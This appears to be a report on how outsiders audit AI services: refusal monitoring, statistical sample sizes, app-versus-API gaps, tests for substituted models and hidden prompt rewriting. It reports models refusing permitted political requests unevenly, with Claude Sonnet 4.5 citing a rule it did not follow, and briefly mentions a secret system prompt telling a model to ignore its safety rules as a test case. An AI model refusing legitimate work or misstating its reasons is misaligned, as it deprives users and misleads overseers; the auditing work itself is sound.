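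The rates also leave out replies that neither repeated the text in full nor openly refused. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it wrote instead that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes offered a version with the graphic parts removed, and other replies stopped partway and asked whether to continue. The team kept such replies out of the regular monitoring because sorting them took too much manual work. A model that began summarising passages it had previously refused to repeat would therefore appear to have become more open.

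AI Watchman reports two changes that OpenAI had not announced. One was in GPT-4.1, whose refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025. Neither GPT-5 nor OpenAI's public moderation filter became stricter on the subject. Each topic had at most ten pages, so the rise amounts to about four pages. GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent across topics. Over the whole period, it refused 173 pages on some occasions and repeated them on others, more than the roughly 120 it refused in a typical run. A change of this size in one topic out of 421 could easily be chance.

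The evidence for the other change is better. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. The team then sent GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It explicitly refused the "Abortion" page 88 times and failed to repeat it the other 12 times. It never refused a control page about skilled workers. If GPT-4.1 had always refused the "Abortion" page this often, the page would have been unlikely to get through several earlier runs, so the rise was probably real. The reruns also revealed refusals that single runs had missed. GPT-4.1 refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though the regular monitoring had never recorded a refusal for that page.

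Texas passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September. Dai and colleagues say a link is possible, but that they can only speculate. They estimate that monitoring the three chat models weekly would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in API fees. Repeating every prompt enough times to calculate error margins could raise the cost a hundredfold.

### A filter that outsiders can query

OpenAI also offers programmers a moderation endpoint, which takes a text and returns an overall flag and scores for categories such as violence, sexual content and self-harm. Dai and colleagues sent it the Wikipedia pages without any instruction. It flagged 2.4% of them, and violence accounted for 81.5% of the flags. The flagged texts included summaries of police dramas and an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

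The endpoint flagged sensitive Chinese topics more than any other category, at 5.2%. Based on the scores, the most common reason was again violence, which makes political censorship a less likely explanation than an auditor might think from the total alone.

An auditor who queries the endpoint sees a filter's decisions without a chat model in between. But ChatGPT may use a different filter, or the same one with different thresholds, and a flag does not show what the app does next. AI Watchman's website includes an emulated ChatGPT, which counts a page as refused if either the endpoint or the latest GPT model in the study rejects it. The team based the emulation on earlier research into how ChatGPT works. It estimates what ChatGPT users would see, but nobody checked it against the app.

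### Criticising governments

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 the Board tested whether ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were less likely to criticise governments that punish criticism.

The study covered five places that actively enforce laws against insulting the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Each place had four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government as a whole. Of the seven prompts, two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for a justification of violence or a violent limerick.

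The researchers sent each prompt five times, in English, from an address in Australia, and obtained 13,524 usable replies. They reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the content filters those services add, so the refusals probably came mostly from the models themselves.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The averages hide large differences between models, as the figures for eight of them show:

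| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1). The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. The raw averages imply a ratio of only about 3, partly because they mix models that refuse often with models that never do.

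Ten places are also too few to show that speech laws are the cause. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. This suggests that Claude was reacting at least partly to how sensitive a subject is. The Board says it cannot tell whether the pattern comes from training data, later fine-tuning or deliberate restrictions.

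The models' explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, and in one reply it said its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". But it made the same flyer against Donald Trump and against King Charles all five times.

Models refused 41% of requests for opinions and more than 90% of requests for violent material in both groups of places. But when they did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. Of the 232 replies advising against protest there, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such replies about permissive places. The comparison gives more weight to models that rarely refuse, because it includes only replies that gave an opinion.

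Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press asked several AI companies about the study and got no immediate replies. Her article opens with Claude, "Anthropic's chatbot", refusing to make pamphlets, but the Board did not test any chatbot app, including Claude's.

Meta, one of the companies the Board tested, funds it through a trust that Meta does not control. The Board says that Meta had no role in the research, and the published results are not favorable to Meta's Llama model. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the Board wants to extend its work to AI companies, none of which has publicly shown interest. The Board may therefore have its own interest in the outcome, since a finding that these companies need human rights advice would support that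 goal. It published its prompts and refusal criteria, so others can repeat the test.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a model refuses 20% of questions about one country and 30% about another. To detect the difference reliably, an auditor needs about 290 independent prompts for each country:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more prompts, such as about 1,090 per group to tell 20% from 25%.

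Counterfactual pairs can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose the system refuses 15% of the questions only when they are about one country, and 5% only when they are about the other. The overall refusal rates still differ by ten percentage points, but about 155 pairs are enough, or 310 prompts instead of 580. Comparing two versions of the same question requires fewer prompts because differences between questions no longer add noise.

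A run without refusals doesn't prove that the model never refuses. If the true refusal rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the data are compatible with any rate up to roughly that level. Grok 4 Fast, for example, refused none of the Board's requests for critical material, which used 80 different prompts. Even if those prompts were fully independent, its true refusal rate for similar requests could be almost 4%.

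The Board sent each of those prompts five times, which gives about 400 replies. The limit would fall to 0.75% if these replies were independent, but repeats show how consistently the model treats one wording and reveal little about how it treats others. With m repeats of each of k prompts, the replies are equivalent to about km / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. For each model, the Board had 40 different requests for critical material about the restrictive places, and thus about 200 replies. These are equivalent to about 48 independent replies if r is 0.8, and to only 40 if the model always treats the same prompt the same way.

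That is plenty to detect a gap as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but it would often miss a gap of ten points. Even the 40 prompts overlap, since a flyer against Xi Jinping and one against China's president are nearly the same request. The Board's statistical model accounts for some of this overlap by grouping replies by place and target, which helps explain its wide confidence interval. Translations call for the same caution, because Lipphardt and colleagues' 240 replies come from only 20 statements, each in a dozen languages.

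Long-running monitoring can also produce false alarms. AI Watchman follows 52 categories on five systems, counting DeepSeek's two languages separately, for a total of 260 trend lines. If an auditor tested each one for a change at the 5% level, about 13 would look significant in every round by chance. A sudden jump is therefore a reason to collect more data, as Dai and colleagues did for abortion.

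### Refusals that may be justified

A high refusal rate is not necessarily a fault. Few people would object to most models refusing to justify violence against a head of state. DeepSeek has to comply with Chinese law. Stanusch and colleagues wanted Copilot to block more election questions than it did. Dai and colleagues accept that whether a refusal is appropriate depends on who is asking and why, and that a history class may need material that other users do not.

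An audit of consistency tests whether a model treats matching requests alike, and a model can pass by refusing all of them or none. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 Fast have very different policies on political flyers, but both treated the two groups of countries about equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, and it also broke its own stated rule. An auditor can report these results without deciding whether chatbots should make protest flyers at all.

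But the auditor still has to decide which requests match. Handing out a flyer against the king can lead to prison in Thailand but not in Britain, so a developer could defend the difference as protecting users. The Board replies that such refusals also affect people in free countries, such as demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against China. Its flyer prompt did not test this reasonable worry. The prompt began "There is a protest in" and then named the country the flyer would criticise, which suggested that someone would hand out the flyer there. Moving the protest to Brisbane in the same prompt would show how much of the gap comes from concern about the user's safety.

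## Checking whether the version tested is the version people use

The Oversight Board reached its ten models through cloud services, with the services' own content filters switched off. This made sense for a study of the models, but it doesn't show what happens when someone asks the Claude app for the same protest flyer. Many audits have this problem because a program can send thousands of prompts through an API, while researchers often have to type them into an app by hand.

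The system researchers test can differ from the one people use in three ways. A company may run the same model with different software in its app and its API. A service may pass some requests to another model, perhaps without telling the user. The company may also change the system after the audit.

### Gemini and ChatGPT in the app and through the API

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether apps are stricter than APIs. The team included most of the researchers from the study of 12 countries and 13 languages. In October 2025, they sent 100 statements and questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through each company's API and once through its web app, and collected 400 replies. There were 20 prompts each on religion, politics, hate speech, and sexuality and gender, and 20 on other subjects such as drugs and violence.

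Three judges then compared the app's and the API's replies to each prompt and decided which was more moderated, meaning more filtered or evasive. Two were language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the third was a pair of the paper's authors, who rated the replies together. The table shows how many times out of 100 each judge picked the app's reply as more moderated and how many times the API's. In the remaining comparisons, the judge saw no difference.

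| Judge | Gemini: app stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: app stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the authors | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The apps came out stricter in all six comparisons, but most of the differences are too small to support the paper's conclusion that the apps are consistently stricter.

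A sign test shows why. It ignores ties and treats each remaining comparison as a coin toss, as it would be if the app and the API were equally strict. GPT-4o rated 27 of the Gemini pairs as different, and they split 18 to 9. A split at least that uneven comes up about 12% of the time in 27 coin tosses (p ≈ 0.12). For ChatGPT's 18 to 13, p is about 0.47, and for the authors' own ratings it is 0.75 and 0.63. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Combining GPT-4o's two results gives 36 to 22 and a p of about 0.09, which overstates the evidence because both chatbots answered the same prompts.

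The study was too small to reliably detect the difference it was testing for. If the app is really stricter in two out of three disagreements, an auditor needs about 70 disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the rate GPT-4o found disagreements for Gemini, that would take about 250 prompts.

Chance would produce a split like Claude Haiku's 42 to 6 less than once in a million times, so the split had some other cause. It is less clear that the cause was moderation. On ChatGPT's replies, Claude Haiku gave the same rating as the human judges in only 14% of cases. ChatGPT's app replies were also about twice as long as its API replies, averaging 2,752 characters against 1,389, and a longer reply has more room for caveats. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Haiku also rated Gemini's app replies stricter, even though they were shorter than Gemini's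 API replies.

The team also used the classifier from its earlier study, which labels each reply separately. It labelled 82% of the app replies and 58% of the API replies as moderated. This gap came entirely from ChatGPT, for which the rates were 86% in the app and 26% through the API. For Gemini, the rates were 78% in the app and 89% through the API, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. The classifier flagged just the API reply for 15 Gemini prompts and just the app reply for 4, a difference with a p-value of about 0.02. For both chatbots, it flagged more replies from the interface that produced longer ones.

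Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they included no harmless prompts for comparison. If ChatGPT's app also writes longer, more cautious answers about baking bread, the difference is in general style and has little to do with sensitive subjects. They also collected only one reply per prompt from each interface. A second run through the API would have shown how often a judge sees a difference between two replies from the same system.

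The instructions also differed slightly. The researchers began every prompt by telling the model that it was an expert at responding to statements. They put this in the system prompt when they used the API, but in the app they put it in the user's message, which came after the company's own system prompt.

Apps and APIs can still behave differently. In AI Forensics' 2024 test, the Gemini app blocked all ten campaign prompts, while the API's election block stopped none of them. Ten prompts were enough to detect a difference that large (p ≈ 0.002). The 2025 study tested for a much subtler difference, and its results are compatible with a modest difference or none.

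### Voting answers before the 2026 midterms

A company can also defend itself by pointing to the interface the researchers chose. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. The testers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had analysed 151,872 answers by late October.

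The non-profit's founder, Gardner (2026), reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of a sample of October answers about how to vote stated a fact that was wrong or out of date. About 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

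NPR covered the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had got similar results on the web.

Anthropic's objection is plausible, since the system prompts it publishes for its apps do not apply to the API, but it doesn't show how many answers the missing safeguards would have changed. "Comparable" is also vague. If the testers checked 100 questions on each interface, error rates of 33% and 22% could still differ by chance, so a check that small could miss a drop of a third in Claude's errors. To settle the dispute, someone would have to ask the same questions on both interfaces on the same days and publish how many Claude got wrong on only one of them.

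If the errors were specific to the API, they would still matter to people who use other companies' products built on Claude, but reporting them to voters who use the Claude app would be misleading. The ranking of the services would also be doubtful, because it would compare AI Overviews, a finished product within Google's search results, with answers from Claude's API, where the model lacks part of its usual software.

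The interface may affect the Spanish results too. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish voting answers were "a refusal, an error or no answer", compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal may come from the model, but an error or an empty reply may come from the connection the testers used. A voter using the app might never see that error or empty reply.

### When a company announces a switch

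Even a test in the right app may reach a model other than the one intended. When a request to Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, is flagged, the app sends it to a weaker model and shows a notice, while the API rejects it by default.

Suppose an auditor asks 100 biology questions and the filter flags 30 of them. Fable refuses 2% of the questions it receives, and the weaker model refuses 20% of those passed on to it. In the app, the auditor would measure a refusal rate of 7.4%:

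0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%

Through the API, the 30 flagged requests would all fail, and the rate would be 31.4%:

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 100% = 31.4%

In this invented example, one model produces very different results on two interfaces even though its weights are the same. The API looks stricter here. The auditor can deal with the problem by saving the label on each reply and reporting each model's results separately.

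OpenAI's router for sensitive ChatGPT messages, disclosed in September 2025, was harder to account for. The router handled each message separately, so even if an auditor asked ChatGPT after every message which model was active, that question might go to a different model from the message it was about.

Lipphardt and colleagues collected ChatGPT's replies a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the router, and they deliberately chose sensitive prompts. Some of the app's replies may therefore have come from a different model than the API's replies. That could make the app look stricter or more long-winded even if OpenAI applied the same moderation rules to both.

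### Comparing two collections of replies

Other switches are unannounced. Many companies rent out models that someone else developed, and they can save money by running a cheaper model under the same name or by compressing the genuine one, storing its weights with fewer digits (quantization). An auditor then has to work out from the replies alone whether the model is the right one.

One reply is rarely enough, because a model writes something different each time. An early solution, from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, was to compare two collections of replies. One collection comes from the API under test. The other is a reference sample, meaning replies known to come from a particular version of the model. The test has four steps:

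1. Send the same 20 to 25 prompts to both systems and collect about ten replies to each prompt from each system.
2. Take two replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character or word. This count is their similarity.
3. Calculate the average similarity S within each collection and between the two, and combine the averages into a distance: D = S(reference, reference) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(reference, API).
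4. Shuffle the replies between the two collections many times and recalculate D each time. If hardly any shuffle gives a distance as large as the real one, the systems probably differ.

If both collections come from the same system, replies from different collections should be about as similar as replies from the same collection, and D will be close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized models and for models with a hidden watermark in their text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of the small Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all its endpoints passed. The researchers disclose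 this connection and did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

Later studies have been less favourable to the test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test detected smaller quantized models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host.

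The test can also flag trivial differences. One host's API left out the space at the start of each reply, so every character was one position off, and the test flagged the host every time. When researchers put the space back, the flag rate fell to 21%.

### Ranking each reply against the genuine model

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found the missing space in a comparison in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Their own test needs only one API reply per prompt, but the auditor must be able to run the genuine model's weights.

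The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the API and has a local copy of the model answer each of them 100 times. The auditor then uses the local copy to score how unexpected the words in each reply are. At each point in a text, a language model ranks all possible next tokens (words or parts of words) from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the reply's tokens.

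For example, take a reply of four tokens with ranks 1, 2, 1 and 4. The natural logarithms of these ranks are 0, 0.69, 0 and 1.39, so the score is 0.52. Suppose that 83 of the 100 local replies to the same prompt score lower, four have exactly the same score and 13 score higher. To break the tie, the auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.25. The reply's position r is then:

r = (83 + 0.25 × 4) / 100 = 0.84

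This one result can't show whether the API is running the genuine model, since 16% of genuine replies would land above 0.84, so the test combines the results from all the prompts. If the model is genuine, the API's reply to each prompt is like one more local reply and is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, the positions should be evenly spread.

To measure how uneven they are, the test sorts the positions and compares them with perfectly even spacing. Suppose there were only four prompts, with positions of 0.62, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.97. Even spacing would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The test, called the Cramér–von Mises test, adds up the squared gaps and a small constant that depends on the number of prompts, n:

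1/(12n) + (0.125 − 0.62)² + (0.375 − 0.84)² + (0.625 − 0.91)² + (0.875 − 0.97)² ≈ 0.57

All four API replies used less likely words than most of the local replies did. With four prompts, the genuine model would score above 0.45 less than 5% of the time, so the auditor would conclude that this API is running something else.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on hosts that answer only some requests with a substitute model. They varied the substitute's share from none to all and averaged the detection rate over the whole range. For models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the average was between 39% and 64%, depending on the model. The test mostly missed 8-bit versions, with an average between 5% and 13%. False alarms occurred in 6% to 9% of tests that compared the same model on two types of chip.

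The test was much better at detecting hidden instructions. When the researchers added a secret system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, the average detection rate was between 86% and 90%. Detecting such instructions may be more useful to an auditor of hidden layers than detecting quantization, which often changes the replies very little.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

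The rank test doesn't work on GPT or Claude because an auditor can't run their weights. The best recent alternative for closed models uses what a model gets right and wrong.

Models mostly agree on well-known facts and guess inconsistently about very obscure ones. In between are questions, such as the length of a minor river, that a particular model may answer the same way each time, often wrongly, while other models give different answers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, builds a test from such questions. On fresh attempts, the four models examined repeated their earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave those answers only 44% to 79% of the time.

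The auditor uses the developer's official API to generate questions about obscure facts, each with a numerical answer, then asks it each question several times with varied wording or different settings. The auditor keeps only the questions that get consistent answers, puts them to the official API once more to measure how often its answers change, and then sends them to the company under suspicion.

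GPT-5.4, for example, gave inconsistent answers to about five of its 317 questions (1.6%). Because a count that small could be low by chance, the test assumes the true rate could be as high as about 4%. It would therefore flag a reseller only if its answers differed from the official ones on about 20 of the 317 questions.

Fang and colleagues tried this method on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 substitutions in which a reseller replaced one model with another in the same price class or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials, which alone is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. Another 28 trials in September 2026 and 30 with changed settings also produced no false alarms. If all 74 trials were independent, the rate would probably be below about 4%.

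The trials with changed settings covered six combinations of role instructions, temperature (how randomly the model chooses its words) and added documents. The older two-sample test raised an alarm in 29 of the 30 trials, although the right model was answering each time. These were false alarms about the model, but the test had probably detected a real change in the replies. That might be useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a company has added hidden instructions.

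The researchers then tested resellers that offer well-known models through their own APIs. They flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, though two of the seven were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models. The most extreme was an endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6, whose answers differed from the official ones on 47.9% of the questions, while repeated answers from the official API differed on 4.3%. None of the six endpoints sold as GPT-5.4 was flagged. A mismatch does not prove fraud, but it is hard to think of a legitimate setting that would change almost half of a model's answers.

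The test is weaker if the reseller substitutes only some of the replies. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it reached a 95% detection rate once a cheap substitute answered 15% to 34% of requests. For substitutes of similar quality, the share had to be 22% to 55%. These figures assume that the reseller picks requests at random. A router like OpenAI's, which reacted to emotional messages, would presumably not redirect questions about rivers, and a dishonest reseller might recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model.

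The comparison also uses the official API as its standard, so it can show that a reseller is serving a different model, but not whether the official API itself runs the advertised model.

### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

Services that host models with published weights rarely all use the same settings. They choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees, and sometimes add a standard system prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm Technologies designed a test that tolerates these differences (*API-TAIL*, 2026).

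They reasoned that a setting changes all of a host's replies a little, whereas occasional substitution leaves most replies untouched and makes a few of them very odd. Their test takes one reply to each of 200 prompts and runs it through a local copy of the model. This gives the probability of every token, and the less probable a token is, the more surprising it is. Each reply then gets a score:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

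The test then finds the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. Finally, it counts the replies that still score above 3.

In theory, fewer than one genuine reply in 200 should score that high, but an honest host can produce several, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore ran the model locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and set a limit that honest hosts would rarely exceed. For short replies from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven. When they left the settings that discourage repetition out of this calibration, the test flagged the model's own developer in 26.9% of audits.

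With those settings included, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. When the host replaced 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The test had most trouble detecting the previous release of the same model, which it caught in only 33% or 42% of audits with short replies, depending on the host. With longer replies from the developer's own platform, the detection rate for this substitute never rose above 7%, even when the older version wrote a quarter of the replies.

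The test flagged one host, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of audits with long ones. As with the other tests, a flag can therefore mean that the host is running the right model with extra instructions.

Mei and colleagues report that the two-sample test and the rank test detected none of the 10% substitutions once they were calibrated to tolerate the same honest settings. This result warrants some caution because Zhu's, Fang's and Mei's teams each found their own test to be the best overall. The teams also set different tasks. KBF's 155 out of 155 is for resellers that replace every reply, which is much easier to detect than replacing one in ten.

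The tests differ most in what an auditor needs in order to use them:

| Test | Needed for comparison | Size and cost of one audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' two-sample test | Earlier replies from the same API, or the weights | 200 to 250 replies, under $1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' rank test | The weights | 100 replies, plus 10,000 generated locally |
| Fang and colleagues' KBF | Earlier replies from the official API | 105 to 681 questions in the first 16 models' sets; $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested |
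| Mei and colleagues' API-TAIL | The weights | 200 replies, under $0.16, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics chip |

KBF also has a start-up cost, because the auditor has to find suitable questions for each model. Finding them for six leading models cost $7.07 in total, and at these prices money is not a good reason to skip the check.

### Detecting change over time

An auditor can also use an earlier sample to find out whether a closed model has changed since the audit. The auditor saves replies to a fixed set of prompts on the first day, sends the same prompts again later, and runs the two-sample test on the old and new replies. The first sample has to be collected before the model changes, because outsiders can't get replies from a version once the company has withdrawn it.

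Even a small change to a model's weights can affect its replies on unrelated subjects. Gao's team trained a small Llama model further on computer code, then tested it by having it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through 1,000 training examples, the two-sample test detected the change more than half the time.

The test can miss an added filter, because the filter may act on only one subject. If a company starts blocking questions about abortion, for example, the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles about banks will stay the same. The saved prompts should therefore include some on the audit's own subject as well as harmless ones. If only the replies on the sensitive subject change, the company has probably altered a filter or an instruction. If the harmless replies change too, it may have replaced the model. With both kinds of prompt, AI Forensics might have been able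 to tell why Copilot was blocking fewer election questions after three months.

KBF questions could help distinguish a new model from new instructions. In Fang's trials, changing the role instructions or temperature hardly affected the answers, while switching to a different model changed them detectably every time. So if the two-sample test detects a change but the factual answers stay the same, new instructions or settings are the likelier cause. This is less certain for minor updates, because a developer can retrain a model to refuse more often without changing its answers to factual questions about rivers.

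All four tests were built for APIs, but most people use apps. The factual questions might be the easiest to move to an app. KBF puts up to ten of them in one message, so a researcher could type in 300 with a few dozen messages. Web search would have to be off so that the app couldn't look up the answers. The researcher would also need to compare the replies with an earlier sample from the same app, because a mismatch with the API could come from the different software around the model.

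## Finding out how a prompt was rewritten

Even if an auditor knows which model answered, that model may have received a different prompt from the one the auditor typed. An early documented case involved DALL·E 2. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make the model's pictures of people better reflect the world's population. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. The announcement did not explain how the technique worked.

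### Words on a sign

Users had an answer the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and DALL·E 2 drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research had similar results. His prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", and a pixel-art version produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE".

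The trick works because the prompt stops where the text of the sign should begin. If the service adds "black" to the end, the model receives "a person holding a sign that says black" and writes the word on the sign. In a complete prompt, such as "a portrait of a firefighter", the same added word would change only the firefighter's appearance, and nobody could tell whether the model would have produced that appearance without it.

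The words that filled the empty signs probably came from the rewritten prompt, though the model could have made them up. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt. A model making up text would also be unlikely to keep choosing words for race and gender.

The signs are poor evidence of how often the service added words. People post the striking results and leave out the blank signs. A blank sign also doesn't prove that the service left the prompt unchanged. The model may have failed to draw the added word, or the service may have put it somewhere other than the end of the prompt. Baio concluded that the service changed some prompts but not all.

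The signs also don't reveal the rule. An OpenAI spokesperson described it to New Scientist, saying that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts about people, "with weights based on the world's population". The company declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests. An outsider checking the weights would have had to repeat one prompt hundreds of times and compare the words on the signs with population figures. Even then, the results might have been misleading, because DALL·E 2 often misspelled words and may have spelled some better than others. The stated rule also doesn't quite fit Baio's prompt, which, as Offert and Phan quote it, does not mention a person. Either the rule applied more widely than OpenAI said or the quotation leaves something out.

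The test suits a service that adds words to the end of a prompt. A language model that rewrites the whole prompt, like DALL·E 3's, would presumably complete the unfinished sentence.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could create pictures of people. A few weeks later, a widely shared post on X showed that the prompt "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" had produced images of a Native American man, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. Other users posted generated images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. On 22 February, Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

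Viral posts are not a representative sample. Before Google paused the image generator, a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other people, and it drew white people. The Post's story, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News as *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), says it was unclear how widespread the problem was.

The next day, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan, a senior vice president at the company, admitted two faults. Google's "tuning to ensure that Gemini showed a range of people" had not allowed for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan did not mention prompt rewriting.

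Journalists offered different accounts of the missing mechanism. In its heading for the explanation, Michigan Public (2024) blamed a "fine-tuning" error, which would place the fault in the model's weights. In *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024), Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" into prompts. Part of its evidence was weak because it came from an X user who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe the process.

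Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* stated as fact that prompt rewriting had caused Gemini's apparent refusals to draw white men, whereas Raghavan blamed refusals on excessive caution. An article from the Australian Academy of the Humanities was more careful, saying that nobody knew for certain whether Gemini used prompt transformation.

These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Engineers can "tune" a product by retraining the model or by editing the instructions for a rewriting step, so Google's wording fits either method.

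Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, offered the Post a possible explanation other than added words. Gemini might have generated, say, ten images, ranked them by skin tone and displayed the top four. Google declined to answer the Post's questions.

Ranking alone is unlikely to explain the images of the Founding Fathers. If the model drew a Founding Father as non-white 5% of the time, the chance of a batch of ten containing at least four such images, enough to fill the screen, would be about 0.1%. Critics were looking for extreme results and might have found a rare one, but similar images appeared for several other historical prompts, which suggests that something intervened before or during generation.

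Prompt rewriting is probably the best explanation, because OpenAI had already used it for the same purpose and it would produce just this kind of mistake, but the evidence is circumstantial. An auditor could have learned more by sending the same prompts to Imagen 2, the image model behind the feature, outside the Gemini app. If Imagen 2 had drawn white Founding Fathers in that test, the cause would most likely have been in the app's software.

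### When the service returns the revised prompt

If the API returns the revised prompt, auditors can read the added words instead of inferring them. For example, when researchers sent DALL·E 3 the prompt "a family", the revised prompt described an East Asian mother and a Caucasian father at a picnic, with a Black girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler.

App users normally don't see the revised prompt, and the app may rewrite prompts differently from the API. With GPT-Image-1.5, a newer OpenAI model, programmers can choose which language model does the rewriting, so an audit through the API tests the model the auditor chose, which may not be the one ChatGPT uses. The researchers who tested "a family" also got no revised prompt when the service refused a request, so this evidence is missing for the most sensitive subjects.

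Some companies don't return the rewritten prompt. Google's API provided revised prompts for Imagen 4 but not for Gemini 3 Pro. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used to return them for its image service, but since about March 2026 it has returned an empty string instead, though it still rewrites prompts.

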